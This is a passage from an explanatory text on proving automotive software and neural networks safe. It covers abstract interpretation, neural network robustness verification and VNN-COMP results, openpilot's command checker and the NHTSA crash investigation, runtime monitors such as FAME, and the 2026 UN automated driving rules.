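Testing a battery charge estimator shows its answers only for the inputs tried, whereas a proof can cover a whole range of inputs at once. Commercial tools already produce such proofs for C programs with millions of lines, and researchers apply related mathematics to neural networks, but the statements proved in the two cases are quite different.

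### A divisor that is never zero

Suppose the pedal module divides one channel's reading by a number derived from the other. *Abstract interpretation* analyses the code without running it, by following sets of possible values in place of single values. The simplest sets are intervals:

| Line of code | Possible values afterwards |
|---|---|
| `low = read_channel();` | low is in [0, 1023] |
| `if (low < 100) low = 100;` | low is in [100, 1023] |
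| `d = low - 50;` | d is in [50, 973] |
| `ratio = high / d;` | d can't be 0, so the division is safe |

At the second line the tool follows both branches. If the reading is below 100, *low* becomes 100; otherwise *low* is between 100 and 1023. The tool then merges the two results into one interval, from 100 to 1023. Four lines of arithmetic are therefore enough to check all 1,024 readings. If the code contains a loop, the tool repeats the calculation until the intervals stop growing.

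An analysis is *sound* if it finds every error of the kind it looks for, so that a run without alarms is a proof. To be sound, the tool may make an interval too wide but never too narrow, and this leads to *false alarms*, warnings about errors that can't happen. Suppose the module also works out how fast the pedal is moving, and divides by the time between two readings:

`end = start + 10; d = end - start;`

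If *start* is in [0, 1000], *end* is in [10, 1010]. Subtracting the intervals puts *d* in [−990, 1010], which includes zero, so the tool raises an alarm although *d* is always 10. The subtraction treats *start* and *end* as if they could vary independently. Tools can avoid this by recording relations between variables, but this makes the analysis slower.

A clean run also proves only that certain errors, such as division by zero, are absent. A pedal module that always reports zero could pass, even though it ignores the pedal. To prove that software does what it should, engineers need a requirement to prove it against. In *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System*, Schmid, Schraufstetter and colleagues (2020) did this for the logic that switches BMW's automated driving system to a backup channel when something fails. One requirement, rated ASIL D, is that the logic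 must activate a working fallback within 200 milliseconds. They used *model checking*, in which a program explores the states that a model of the system can reach, and report finding failures that other analyses would have overlooked. To keep the number of states manageable, they had to limit the combinations of failures and the depth of the search.

### Checking a module before the rest exists

ISO 26262 recommends abstract interpretation, but developers often find it a burden. Analysing the whole program once it is assembled is slow, and errors found that late are expensive to fix. Analysing a module alone raises many false alarms, because the tool has to assume that the missing code could do anything. *Formal Runtime Error Detection During Development in the Automotive Industry* (Hecking-Harbusch, Quante and Schlund, 2023) describes how Bosch made module-level analysis practical.

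Their framework first generates a *harness*, extra code that stands in for the rest of the car's software. For every missing function it writes a stub that may return any value. It also writes a main program that initialises the module and then calls its public functions in every possible order, with every possible input. The analyser Astrée then checks the module together with this harness.

*Contracts* then narrow down "any value". A contract is a condition at the boundary between modules, such as a requirement that a function's input be at least zero. In one example, a function divides 1 by the result of another function, `bar`. Without information about `bar`, Astrée reports a possible division by zero. When the framework analyses the module containing `bar`, it finds that `bar` returns the larger of its input and 1. It stores the contract "the result is at least 1", and the alarm disappears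 in the next run. Other contracts come from interface descriptions that car makers and suppliers already exchange, which often give a range for each value. The framework repeats the analysis across all the modules until the contracts stop changing.

Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues tried this on three systems of 6,000 to 17,000 lines. The table gives the number of alarms and, in brackets, the share of code that the analysis reached.

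| | Whole program | Modules alone | With inferred contracts | With experts' contracts too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance | 131 (84%) | 131 (90%) | 108 (89%) | 102 (89%) |
| Braking | 21 (65%) | 92 (94%) | 12 (99%) | not needed |
| Cruise control | 190 (76%) | 304 (99.8%) | 301 (99.8%) | 173 (99.8%) |

The framework did best on the braking system, where it raised 43 percent fewer alarms than the analysis of the whole program and covered 50 percent more code. It did much worse on the cruise control, where 127 inferred contracts removed three alarms, while 13 contracts written by experts removed 128. Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues attribute this to complicated dependencies between the cruise control's modules.

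The gain in speed is largest for big programs. On a control system of about two million lines, analyzing the whole program took more than three days at low precision, and the team gave up on a high-precision run after several weeks. Analyzing it module by module at high precision took 12 hours. On a library of about one million lines, roughly one alarm in ten warranted a change to the code. The team considers that remarkably high for industrial use, though developers still have to read the other alarms.

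With contracts, each module's proof depends on the others. The proof that `1 / bar(x)` is safe holds only as long as `bar` satisfies its contract. The framework therefore assumes a function's contract when it checks the caller, and separately checks that the function satisfies it. The stored contracts can become out of date during the day, so a full check, for instance every night, updates them.

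### The same arithmetic on two neurons

For a neural network, the property that researchers most often try to prove is *local robustness*. Take an input *x*, such as a photograph of a sign, and a distance *e*. The network is locally robust at *x* if

for every *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖∞ ≤ *e*, decision(*x*′) = decision(*x*).

The distance ‖*x*′ − *x*‖∞ is the largest change in any single input value. If *e* is two shades of grey, every pixel may become up to two shades lighter or darker, independently of the others, and the answer must stay the same.

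A network with one input and two neurons is small enough to check by hand:

- h1 = ReLU(2x)
- h2 = ReLU(x)
- y = h1 − h2 + 0.4

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The answer is "sign" if *y* is positive. At x = 0, *y* is 0.4, so the answer is "sign". To prove local robustness for *e* = 1, we have to show that *y* stays positive for every x between −1 and 1.

The obvious first attempt is to bound each value with an interval. 2x is in [−2, 2], so h1 is in [0, 2], and h2 is similarly in [0, 1]. This gives *y* a lower bound of 0 − 1 + 0.4 = −0.6, so the proof fails, although *y* never actually falls below 0.4. The bound is too low because it combines h1 = 0, which occurs only when x ≤ 0, with h2 = 1, which occurs only when x = 1. The same mistake made it look as if the elapsed time could be zero, and in a deep network it gets worse from layer to layer.

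*Linear relaxation* keeps track of x by enclosing each neuron between straight lines. Between −1 and 1, h2 never rises above the line (x + 1)/2, and h1 never falls below the line x/2. Therefore

y ≥ x/2 − (x + 1)/2 + 0.4 = −0.1.

The two x terms cancel, and the bound improves from −0.6 to −0.1. Other lines below h1 are allowed, and the leading tools adjust the slopes automatically to get the best bound. Here x/2 is already the best choice, but the bound is still slightly too low for a proof.

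*Case-splitting* completes the proof. If x is zero or more, both neurons pass their input through, so y = 2x − x + 0.4, which is at least 0.4. If x is negative, both neurons output zero and y is exactly 0.4. The answer is "sign" in both cases.

One split was enough because both neurons switch at x = 0. In general, *n* neurons that could be on or off have up to 2^*n* combinations, which is more than a billion for 30 neurons. Verifiers therefore alternate between bounding and splitting. They split a case only when its bound is inconclusive, and drop it once the bound proves the property for that case. They also search for counterexamples, since a single one disproves the property.

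### What the tools can prove in 2026

Researchers have compared neural network verifiers every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered in 2025 and the organisers ranked seven tools. In 2026 there were thirteen, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). α,β-CROWN, which combines linear relaxation with case-splitting on a graphics processor, won both years. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples.

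That success rate hides large differences between tasks. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on five of them.

| Task | Weights and other parameters | Inputs that vary | Time limit per case | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 2 minutes | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
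| Large photographs | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Camera images of a car ahead | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 17 minutes on average | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Nobody proved any of the traffic-sign cases. The task has three networks, three photographs for each, and five distances from 1 to 15 brightness levels. On ordinary test images of German signs, two of the networks are right more than 95 percent of the time, and the third 82 percent. To save memory and energy, all three reduce many intermediate results to +1 or −1. When a sum is near zero, a tiny change in the image can flip its result from one to the other, which probably makes these networks easy to fool and their outputs hard to bound. Nine photographs are a small sample, but the results on the largest network in the table suggest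 that size alone doesn't prevent proofs.

Engineers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this tends to make it less accurate. One set of test cases uses networks trained this way on the CIFAR-10 photographs. For changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range, one network was right on 84 percent of the images, and α,β-CROWN could prove it both right and robust on 66 percent. For changes of up to 8/255, about 3 percent of the range, a network of the same design was right on 57 percent and could be proved both right and robust on 35 percent. A sign detector that is right 57 percent of the time would be of little use to a car maker, however robust it is.

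### Who checks the verifier?

A tool in the competition gets ten points for each correct answer and loses 150 for each wrong one. In the main track, eight of the thirteen tools gave a total of 1,135 wrong answers. In most of these, the tool reported a counterexample but failed to supply a valid one, rather than giving a false proof. Agate alone accounts for 955, and its developer blames a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples. Some of the remaining 180 were the same kind of error.

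False proofs are harder to spot, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer and accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. In a task with small vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported that all 200 cases were robust, while α,β-CROWN could prove only 123. ACT may have a better method for transformers, but on the small photographs in 100 classes it proved only 35 cases to α,β-CROWN's 127. ACT received full marks on the transformer task, as would any program that always answered "robust". The task's designers had removed nearly all images with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound tools.

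Another task has hidden counterexamples that the usual searches tend to miss. On that task, α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer in 60, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth overall, gave eight. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave no wrong answers in the entire main track. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

In one task about an adaptive cruise control, the tools contradicted each other but none lost points. α,β-CROWN settled all 50 cases, with 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples. Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17 counterexamples, so α,β-CROWN must have proved at least one case that each of them refuted. The likely reason is rounding. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, whereas a computer rounds after every step, so an output very close to the limit can fall on either side. Under a new rule for 2026, a counterexample that misses the limit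 by no more than 0.0001 earns full points but doesn't count against a tool that claimed a proof. A car maker can't treat either answer as final until someone repeats the check with the arithmetic of the chip in the car.

Ladner and colleagues want every tool to eventually output a proof that a separate program can check. This would also help car makers. Schmid and colleagues had to qualify their model checker under ISO 26262 before they could use its results, and a small proof checker should be much easier to qualify than a verifier that changes every year.

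### Haze instead of pixel distance

Even a correct proof of local robustness gives little assurance about weather. White haze that supplies half the light in each pixel raises the brightness of black lettering from 0.1 to 0.55, a change of 0.45, and that of a white background from 0.9 to 0.95. If we allowed every pixel to change by 0.45 independently, the background could become darker than the lettering, and one speed limit could turn into another. No useful classifier could give the same answer for all those images, so the requirement is impossible to meet at a distance large enough to include this haze.

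Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, replace the distance with a level of disturbance ε between 0 and 1. For haze of colour *C*, each pixel *x* becomes

*x*′ = (1 − ε)·*x* + ε·*C*.

At ε = 0 the image is unchanged, and at ε = 1 only the haze is left. A second formula increases contrast, and a third blurs the image by replacing each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. One number describes each disturbance, so the tool has to examine only a single path of images, whereas local robustness involves thousands of pixels that vary separately.

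DeepCert repeatedly halves the range of ε to find the level at which the network's answer changes. In its test mode, it tries one level at a time, so a correct answer at 0.5 doesn't guarantee one at 0.3. In its formal mode, which Paterson and colleagues demonstrate for haze, a solver covers every level from zero up to the limit. They ran both modes on 30 photographs of one speed sign with two small networks, and the modes agreed every time. Three of the photographs follow, with higher numbers meaning that the network tolerates more.

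| Photograph | Network A: pixel change | Network A: haze | Network B: pixel change | Network B: haze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.623 | 0.006 | 0.525 |
| 47 | 0.006 | 0.592 | 0.006 | 0.752 |
| 114 | 0.002 | 0.451 | 0.002 | 0.225 |

Pixel distance is a poor guide to choosing a network for bad weather. On photograph 4, network B is more robust by pixel distance, but network A tolerates more haze. On photograph 114, the two networks look equal by pixel distance, but A tolerates twice as much haze. A carefully chosen pattern that changes pixels by only 0.002, about half of one brightness level in 255, is invisible to people but enough to fool network A, even though A still reads the same sign through thick haze.

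A haze level is also closer to a safety requirement because engineers can roughly convert it to visibility on the road, as with the stop-sign detector. But apparent robustness to haze can be misleading. Two of the more accurate networks in the study classified a plain haze-coloured image as one particular speed limit, so their answers for that sign hardly got worse as haze increased. In dense fog, the same networks would presumably report that speed limit even where there is no sign.

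### Every input, or inputs near a photograph

The two kinds of proof use closely related mathematics. For example, PyRAT, which came third in 2026, uses abstract interpretation to verify networks. But engineers want "no division by zero" to hold for every input, which Astrée can prove, whereas local robustness can't hold at every input unless the network always gives the same output. Suppose a network outputs "stop sign" for one image and "no sign" for another. If we gradually change the first image into the second, the output must switch at some point, and the network isn't locally robust at images next to that point, however small *e* is.

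Engineers therefore choose which images to prove robustness around, usually from the test set. Two photographs of a sign taken a moment apart will often differ by more than two shades in at least a few pixels, so a proof about the first need not cover the second. A thousand proofs about test images are closer to a thousand very thorough tests than to a proof about the next sign on the road.

Like fault injection, a proof of local robustness doesn't show whether the original decision was right. If a network classifies a 30 km/h sign as 80, a successful proof shows that it will classify all the neighbouring images as 80 too. Testers can restrict the proofs to images that the network classifies correctly, but the evidence of correctness then comes from the labels, and the proof only extends each label to the image's immediate surroundings.

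### Requirements from physics and geometry

Researchers who verify networks against physical requirements object that this criticism applies to one property, not to proof in general. If the inputs are measured quantities, engineers can write requirements that cover whole regions of inputs, much like those for the pedal module. The collision-avoidance networks in the competition take five numbers that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft. An engineer can require, without using any photographs or labels, that the network never reports "no conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. When the first such networks were verified, some checks took days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 cases, many in a few seconds each.

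Another group of cases covers every state within a controller's working range. A *safety certificate* is a network that marks states of a machine as safe or unsafe. The proof must show that every state marked safe respects the safety limits, and that the controller's next step from there always leads to another state marked safe. If both hold, a machine that starts in a safe state never leaves the safe region. Three tools settled all twelve cases, six with proofs and six with counterexamples. These networks have only two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters, and the proof relies on a mathematical model of how the machine moves. If a car's real tyres grip less than the modelled ones, the conclusion may not hold.

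This reply is convincing for controllers and for networks like the battery charge estimator. It is harder to apply to networks that process camera images, because no single pixel has a physical meaning. Researchers have tried two ways around this problem.

In one task for indoor robots, the camera moves forwards or turns slightly, and a detailed geometric model of the room determines how each pixel can change. α,β-CROWN proved that the network's answer stays the same in 93 of 100 cases, but the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a four-thousandth of a degree. A car at 50 km/h travels a hundredth of a millimetre in less than a millionth of a second.

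The other way is to put an image-generating network in front of the network under test. To produce camera images of a car ahead, the generator takes the distance to the car and four numbers that vary the scene. The network under test must then estimate that distance from the image to within a margin. This is a real requirement about driving, with five inputs instead of thousands of pixels. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it doesn't cover a trailer at dusk if the generator never draws one. This is another case of Salay and Czarnecki's grounding problem, since nobody can specify everything that the generator should be able to draw.

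### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

ISO and IEC, its sister organisation for electrical standards, are writing a series on the robustness of neural networks in any industry. Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2021) is a technical report that gives an overview of existing methods and contains no requirements. Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) is a full International Standard on formal methods.

Part 2 arranges the work in three steps. Engineers describe the system as a mathematical model, state the requirement mathematically, and apply a method such as a solver or abstract interpretation. The result is a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. The standard distinguishes four kinds of property:

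- *Stability* is how far the output stays the same when the input varies, which includes local robustness.
- *Sensitivity* is how much the output changes.
- *Relevance* is how strongly each input influences the output compared with the others.
- *Reachability* is whether a system that acts in an environment can get into a given set of states.

According to ISO/IEC, the drawback of local properties is that a guarantee for one test sample doesn't extend to the others. Global properties don't have this problem, but they are harder to define when single inputs have no meaning of their own. The standard also requires engineers to describe the network's domain of use with clearly defined attributes. For a car, this is similar to listing levels of rain, fog and glare under ISO/PAS 8800.

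Part 3 covers statistical methods, which can explore a wider range of conditions than proofs can. The draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) requires a team to name the disturbances that the network should withstand, choose its own thresholds and justify them. The team must then test each disturbance separately where possible, and also in meaningful combinations. Voting on the draft had closed by June 2026, but ISO/IEC still listed the document as under development.

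The draft also addresses the rounding problem from the cruise-control cases. Engineers often train a network on one kind of computer and run it on another with less precise arithmetic. ISO/IEC recommends measuring the effect statistically to verify that the network still meets the thresholds it met before.

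## openpilot: conventionally checked limits around a neural network

Engineers have to repeat a proof about a neural network each time they retrain it, and for camera images the proof covers little of what the car will meet on the road. Some engineers leave the network unverified and verify a small conventional program that limits what the network can make the car do. openpilot, driver-assistance software from the American company comma.ai, works this way, and its code is public. It steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road. It runs on a device that owners fix to the windscreen and plug into the car's wiring. comma.ai's list of *Supported Cars* has 332 entries.

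### Proposed commands and a checker

In the general design, a complex component, such as a neural network, proposes each command, and a simple checker sits between it and the car's brakes or steering. The checker accepts the command, clips it to the nearest permitted value or blocks it. Its programmers have to know which commands are dangerous, but not how the complex component chooses its commands. They can therefore keep the same checker when the network changes, and work on a short program instead of millions of weights.

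The complex component in openpilot is a neural network that predicts where the car should drive from camera images. According to *openpilot 0.11*, comma.ai's notes on that release, openpilot's models have worked without lane lines or other hand-coded features since 2021. The 0.11 model was trained to drive entirely in a simulation where another network generates both the video and the plans. The model contains no written lane-keeping rule for a reviewer to check.

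The checker runs on a separate microcontroller, the panda, which relays openpilot's messages to the car's internal data network. comma.ai's safety documentation gives two main requirements. The driver must always be able to take back control at once, and the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react. The safety code turns these into limits on single messages:

- *Steering.* A command may not exceed a maximum strength, and it may not differ too much from the one before. comma.ai's documentation translates the limits into 0.9 seconds of steering at the maximum to move the car one metre sideways. That corresponds to a constant sideways acceleration of about 2.5 m/s².
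- *Acceleration and braking.* Requests outside a fixed range do not get through. On some cars, the factory cruise control handles the speed and openpilot only steers.
- *Driver override.* When the driver presses the brake or cancels cruise control, openpilot loses its permission to control the car until the driver engages it again.

If a command breaks a limit, the panda discards the whole message instead of clipping the command. openpilot's ordinary control software clips commands beforehand, so in normal driving the panda should have nothing to discard.

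Engineers can treat this checker like the pedal module. Its inputs are a requested command, the previous command, the car's speed and the state of a few pedals and buttons, and a short rule defines the correct output for every combination. comma.ai's engineers write it in C, check it against the MISRA C rules and run unit tests for each supported type of car. They also plant rule violations to test whether the MISRA check detects them. The unit tests must run every line of the safety code, which is statement coverage. Part 6 of ISO 26262 highly recommends the stricter MC/DC at ASIL D. comma.ai says it observes the standard's guidelines, which is weaker than claiming conformity.

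### A swerve and a stopped car

Suppose a checker receives 100 commands a second. It lets the steering command change by at most 1 percent of its maximum from one message to the next, and it allows any acceleration from −3.5 to +2 m/s². The car is travelling at 30 metres a second, or 108 km/h.

| Situation | What the network requests | Checker |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle bend | Steering changes by 0.2%, constant speed | Accepts |
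| Sudden swerve | Steering changes by 60% in one message | Stops |
| Emergency braking on an empty road | −8 m/s² | Stops |
| Car standing 120 metres ahead, which the network misses | Steering unchanged, constant speed | Accepts, 400 times in a row |

In the last row, the car reaches the obstacle after four seconds. All 400 commands are within the limits, and each would be right on an empty road. Tighter limits would not help, because continuing as before is the mildest possible command.

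The braking limit can make matters worse. If the network had recognised the standing car at 120 metres, it could have requested braking of at most 3.5 m/s². Stopping from this speed at that rate takes 129 metres, so the car would still have hit the standing car at about 28 km/h. Braking at 8 m/s² would have stopped it in 56 metres. The limit is still defensible, because without it a network that mistook a shadow for a car could brake at full force in front of a lorry.

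A rule that does catch the fourth case is easy to write. If *v* is the car's speed, *b* the hardest braking available and *t* the delay before the brakes act, the distance *d* to a standing obstacle must satisfy

*d* > *v*·*t* + *v*²/(2*b*).

With a delay of half a second and braking of 8 m/s², the car has to start braking at 71 metres. The formula takes one line of code, and a tool like Astrée could analyse it in moments. But the program needs a value for *d*, and if it takes that value from the driving network, which has failed to detect the other car, it will compute that the road is clear.

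The checker therefore needs its own way to detect the car. One candidate is Salay and Czarnecki's programmed obstacle detector, but their example has a range of only 10 metres, which a car at this speed covers in a third of a second. Radar reaches much further, but it also picks up bridges, signs and parked cars, so many cruise-control systems discard echoes from stationary objects. Making the checker tell a stationary car from a bridge would require solving much of the perception problem that the network was meant to solve.

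### Dividing an ASIL D requirement

ISO 26262 has a formal procedure for relying on a checker, called *ASIL decomposition* (Part 9). Engineers divide one safety requirement between two redundant parts and may then develop one or both to a lower ASIL.

| Original rating | Permitted divisions |
|---|---|
| D | C + A, B + B, or D + QM |
| C | B + A, or C + QM |
| B | A + A, or B + QM |
| A | A + QM |

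If QM counts as 0, A as 1 and so on up to D as 4, the two ratings always add up to the original one. For a network with a checker, the relevant division is D + QM. The checker is developed to ASIL D, and ordinary quality management is enough for the network, at least for this requirement.

The division is valid only if each part can meet the original requirement alone. A limit on steering changes meets "no sudden swerve" whatever the network outputs, but it can't meet "do not hit a standing car", so engineers can't divide that second requirement between the network and the limits. It stays with the network at its full rating unless something else in the car can meet it.

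The two parts must also be sufficiently independent. Engineers have to rule out *cascading* failures, in which one part's failure causes the other's, and *common-cause* failures, in which a single event disables both. If the network and the checker shared a processor, a memory error in one program could overwrite the other's memory. A separate microcontroller is a good defence against this.

A shared sensor causes the second kind of failure. Suppose the checker has its own obstacle detector but uses the same camera as the network. When low sun blinds the camera, both programs report an empty road, and the checker fails when it should step in. Two cameras of the same type pointing the same way would be little better. Even with different sensors, two networks trained on the same pictures may overlook the same unusual trailer.

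A checker that only limits commands avoids this problem because it never uses the camera. It uses the car's speed and pedal signals, which ordinary sensors provide. Checking requirements about the world outside the car requires a second way to perceive that world, with extra sensors, software and training data.

BMW accepted this cost for the automated driving system whose switch-over logic Schmid and colleagues verified. The system has two channels, each with its own sensors, driving software, brakes and power steering. The engine or motor control is the only part without a duplicate, because a car that loses propulsion can still stop safely. The main channel has to meet ASIL D, but ASIL B is enough for the backup because it only operates briefly while the car slows down, which lowers the risk. The lower rating does not come from decomposition. The analysis assumes that no single cause disables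 both channels.

Even this design does not cover every failure of a learned component. The logic switches channels when a control unit diagnoses its own failure or stops sending messages, and a network that overlooks a stationary car triggers neither condition. Schmid and colleagues list an undetected failure in the main channel as one way the whole system can fail.

### Five crashes into stopped or slow vehicles

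Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reports that the US road-safety regulator NHTSA opened Preliminary Evaluation PE26007 on 21 September 2026. The evaluation covers about 30,000 devices of comma.ai's last three generations and the openpilot software on them. In five crashes that resemble the last row of the swerve table, cars with these devices hit stopped or slow-moving vehicles in their own lane. Two of the crashes killed three people in total, and four of the five injured 11 others.

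NHTSA learned of the crashes from reports that companies must file about driver-assistance systems, from a consumer complaint and from police. It has confirmed that the comma.ai system was on or engaged in several of them. Its early review suggests that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to the in-lane vehicles". Opening an investigation does not mean that NHTSA has found the cause. After a preliminary evaluation, the first stage, NHTSA can close the case or move on to an engineering analysis. None of the ten newest cases that NHTSA listed in early December, all opened between 23 October and 19 November, was about comma.ai.

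Investigators still have much to establish. 汽车商业评论's *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026) points out that a device that has power isn't necessarily controlling the car, and that on some models the factory system does the braking. The software also may not have been comma.ai's own version. In one of the fatal crashes, in Louisiana in February 2026, a Toyota RAV4 hit an empty police car stopped in the left lane with its warning lights on, killing two passengers in the back of the Toyota. According to Lambert, comma.ai's crash report said the device appeared to have been running third-party software. IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026) identifies it as FrogPilot, a modified version of openpilot.

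comma.ai had not answered a request for comment when IT之家 published its report on 27 September. Its website already warned that vehicles standing in the lane can impair openpilot's cruise control, that the software limits its own braking by design, and that the driver must be ready to take over at any moment. NHTSA's opening document also quotes the company's advertising, which promises "hands free driving for the car you already have".

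If openpilot failed to detect the vehicles, as NHTSA suspects, the limits on its commands could have worked as designed and made no difference. Because openpilot is open source, anyone can also change the code that enforces the limits, and comma.ai's tests are evidence only about the version its engineers tested. This doesn't show that the limits in FrogPilot, a modified version, were weaker or that they mattered in Louisiana.

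Other makers' systems have trouble with stationary vehicles too. In March, the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported on two fatal crashes in which Fords using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles (NTSB, 2026). The issues it lists include alcohol-impaired driving, flaws in how Ford implemented the system, and the limits of driver monitoring.

Driver monitoring matters because the driver is the only independent observer in such a car. In the example with the stopped car 120 metres ahead, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers 45 metres before braking and 56 metres while braking. That leaves 19 metres, or about 0.6 seconds, to notice that their own car isn't slowing down. openpilot uses a second camera to warn drivers who look away or fall asleep, according to the *openpilot Documentation*. But a driver who is watching the road can still wait too long to brake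 because the system has always braked before.

### Monitors that check the network's answers

A stronger version of the strategy checks the network's description of the road as well as its commands to the car. Some monitors detect unfamiliar inputs, commonly with an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image to a short code and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs images like its training examples well and strange ones badly, so a large difference between the original and the reconstruction signals an unfamiliar input. The pedestrian-braking system in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* includes such a monitor.

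However, detecting unfamiliar images is not a reliable way to detect wrong answers. The autoencoder may accept an image of a police car standing in a lane in clear weather even though the driving network misses the car, and it may raise an alarm over a harmless mural on a lorry. The rate of false alarms is also critical. At 20 images a second, a monitor that wrongly rejects one ordinary image in 1,000 raises a false alarm every 50 seconds on average. Waiting for five alarms in a row, as with the false stop signs, would delay the response by a quarter of a second, in which a car moving at 30 metres a second travels 7.5 metres.

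Other monitors check formal rules. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, present one called FAME, the Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment (it has no connection with the EU-funded glossary of that name). It addresses *silent failures*, confident wrong answers that come without any error message. Engineers first write a requirement in *signal temporal logic*, a notation for how measured values may change over time. One example is

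G((dist < 30 ∧ is_ped) ⟹ F[0, 0.1](conf > 0.8)).

G means "always", and F[0, 0.1] means "at some moment within the next 0.1 seconds". The formula therefore requires the network's confidence to exceed 0.8 within 0.1 seconds whenever it reports a pedestrian less than 30 metres away. A tool translates the formula into a small C or C++ program, which runs beside the network and reads its inputs and outputs. If the network breaks the rule, the program can trigger a controlled stop, hand over to a simpler backup, or slow the car and alert the driver. The engineers keep the data from each violation to retrain the network or correct the rule.

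The engineers also inject sensor faults and simulate rain, fog and glare to find weaknesses in the rules before release. This resembles FMEA and fault injection for conventional software, except that the engineers test whether the requirement is adequate as well as whether the program meets it.

### What FAME caught in simulation

Yang and Wang tested FAME in a driving simulator with YOLOv4, a widely used object detector. For any object the network classified as a pedestrian within a 30-metre cone ahead, their rule required a detection confidence above 0.8 in at least 90 percent of frames. The monitor used less than 0.1 percent of the detector's processor time and under one megabyte of memory.

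| | Runs | Runs in which the detector broke the requirement unnoticed | Caught by the monitor | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult conditions | 100 | 31 | 29 | not given |
| Normal conditions | 100 | – | – | 0 |

In one difficult run, a letterbox partly hid a pedestrian, and the detector's confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames. Three bad frames break a 90 percent rule if the pedestrian is in view for 20 frames but not for 40. In another run, glare from a low sun made the detector lose a pedestrian for 12 frames. The monitor had been tracking the pedestrian and raised the alarm because people near the car don't suddenly disappear.

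The monitor caught 93.5 percent of the 31 failures. Because the sample is small, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of failures it misses runs from about 1 to 21 percent. Yang and Wang also counted a failure whenever the detector's output broke the formal rule that the monitor checks, so a high score is less surprising than it would be if someone else had defined the failures.

Both misses occurred because the detector classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence, and the rule applies only to objects that the network classifies as pedestrians. Yang and Wang describe this as a gap in the specification and propose a further rule that a real pedestrian must never be classified as a statue. In the simulator, a program can look up which objects are real pedestrians. A car on the road cannot, so this rule, too, needs a second means of perception.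 Similarly, FAME could raise an alarm about a standing car if the network detected the car and then lost it, but not if the network never detected it.

The absence of false alarms is also limited evidence. Yang and Wang calculate, with 95 percent confidence, that the true rate is at most 3.6 percent of normal runs. If a run lasted one minute, a 3.6 percent rate would mean about two false alarms an hour, and few drivers would tolerate a car that braked hard for no reason that often. By the 3/*p* rule, testers would need about 3,000 hours without a false alarm to show that the rate is below one in 1,000 hours. Yang and Wang credit the result to tuning the thresholds on both normal and difficult data, so the monitor may do worse in conditions unlike those in the data.

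### Missed warnings and needless braking

Cars on the road already carry monitors with a similar purpose. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, includes software that should detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into crashes in which this software may have failed to do so in poor visibility. The agency counted nine incidents, one of them fatal, among an estimated 2.4 million cars, and has since upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. The upgrade is not a finding of cause, but sharing a sensor makes the alleged failure likely, since the monitor has to judge the cameras from their own images.

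Automatic emergency braking can also make the opposite error and brake when it shouldn't. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (2026), a letter to Daimler's American truck division, cites 32 reports of trucks from model years 2017 to 2022 braking automatically because of false detections. This investigation is also still open. A truck that brakes hard on a clear motorway endangers the traffic behind it, so engineers who let a checker brake have to analyse its false alarms as a separate hazard with its own ASIL.

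## The UN regulation on automated driving and the Waymo recalls of 2026

A self-driving car combines neural networks, hand-written programs and checkers, and can fail because of how these parts interact, even if each meets its own requirements. Regulators have therefore begun to assess the driving system as a whole, including its record after release. On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved the first international rules for systems that do all the driving. A week earlier, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had filed a recall because its cars had driven into construction zones on freeways.

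### Two treaties and two timetables

The World Forum approved two versions of the rules because countries belong to different treaties. The UN Regulation comes under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation (GTR) comes under a 1998 agreement, to which the United States belongs.

The UN Regulation will count as adopted and enter into force around 30 January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of the members of the 1958 agreement object. In a treaty notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave them six months to do so. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had reported after the vote that the rules would enter into force in about a month, which was too early for the Regulation. The Regulation's number isn't final, since the notice gives it as "[185]" and the drafters put square brackets around text they haven't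 settled.

The GTR has no single date from which it binds manufacturers. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of a GTR into national rules. A country that can't do so has to tell the World Forum why.

### What a manufacturer has to show

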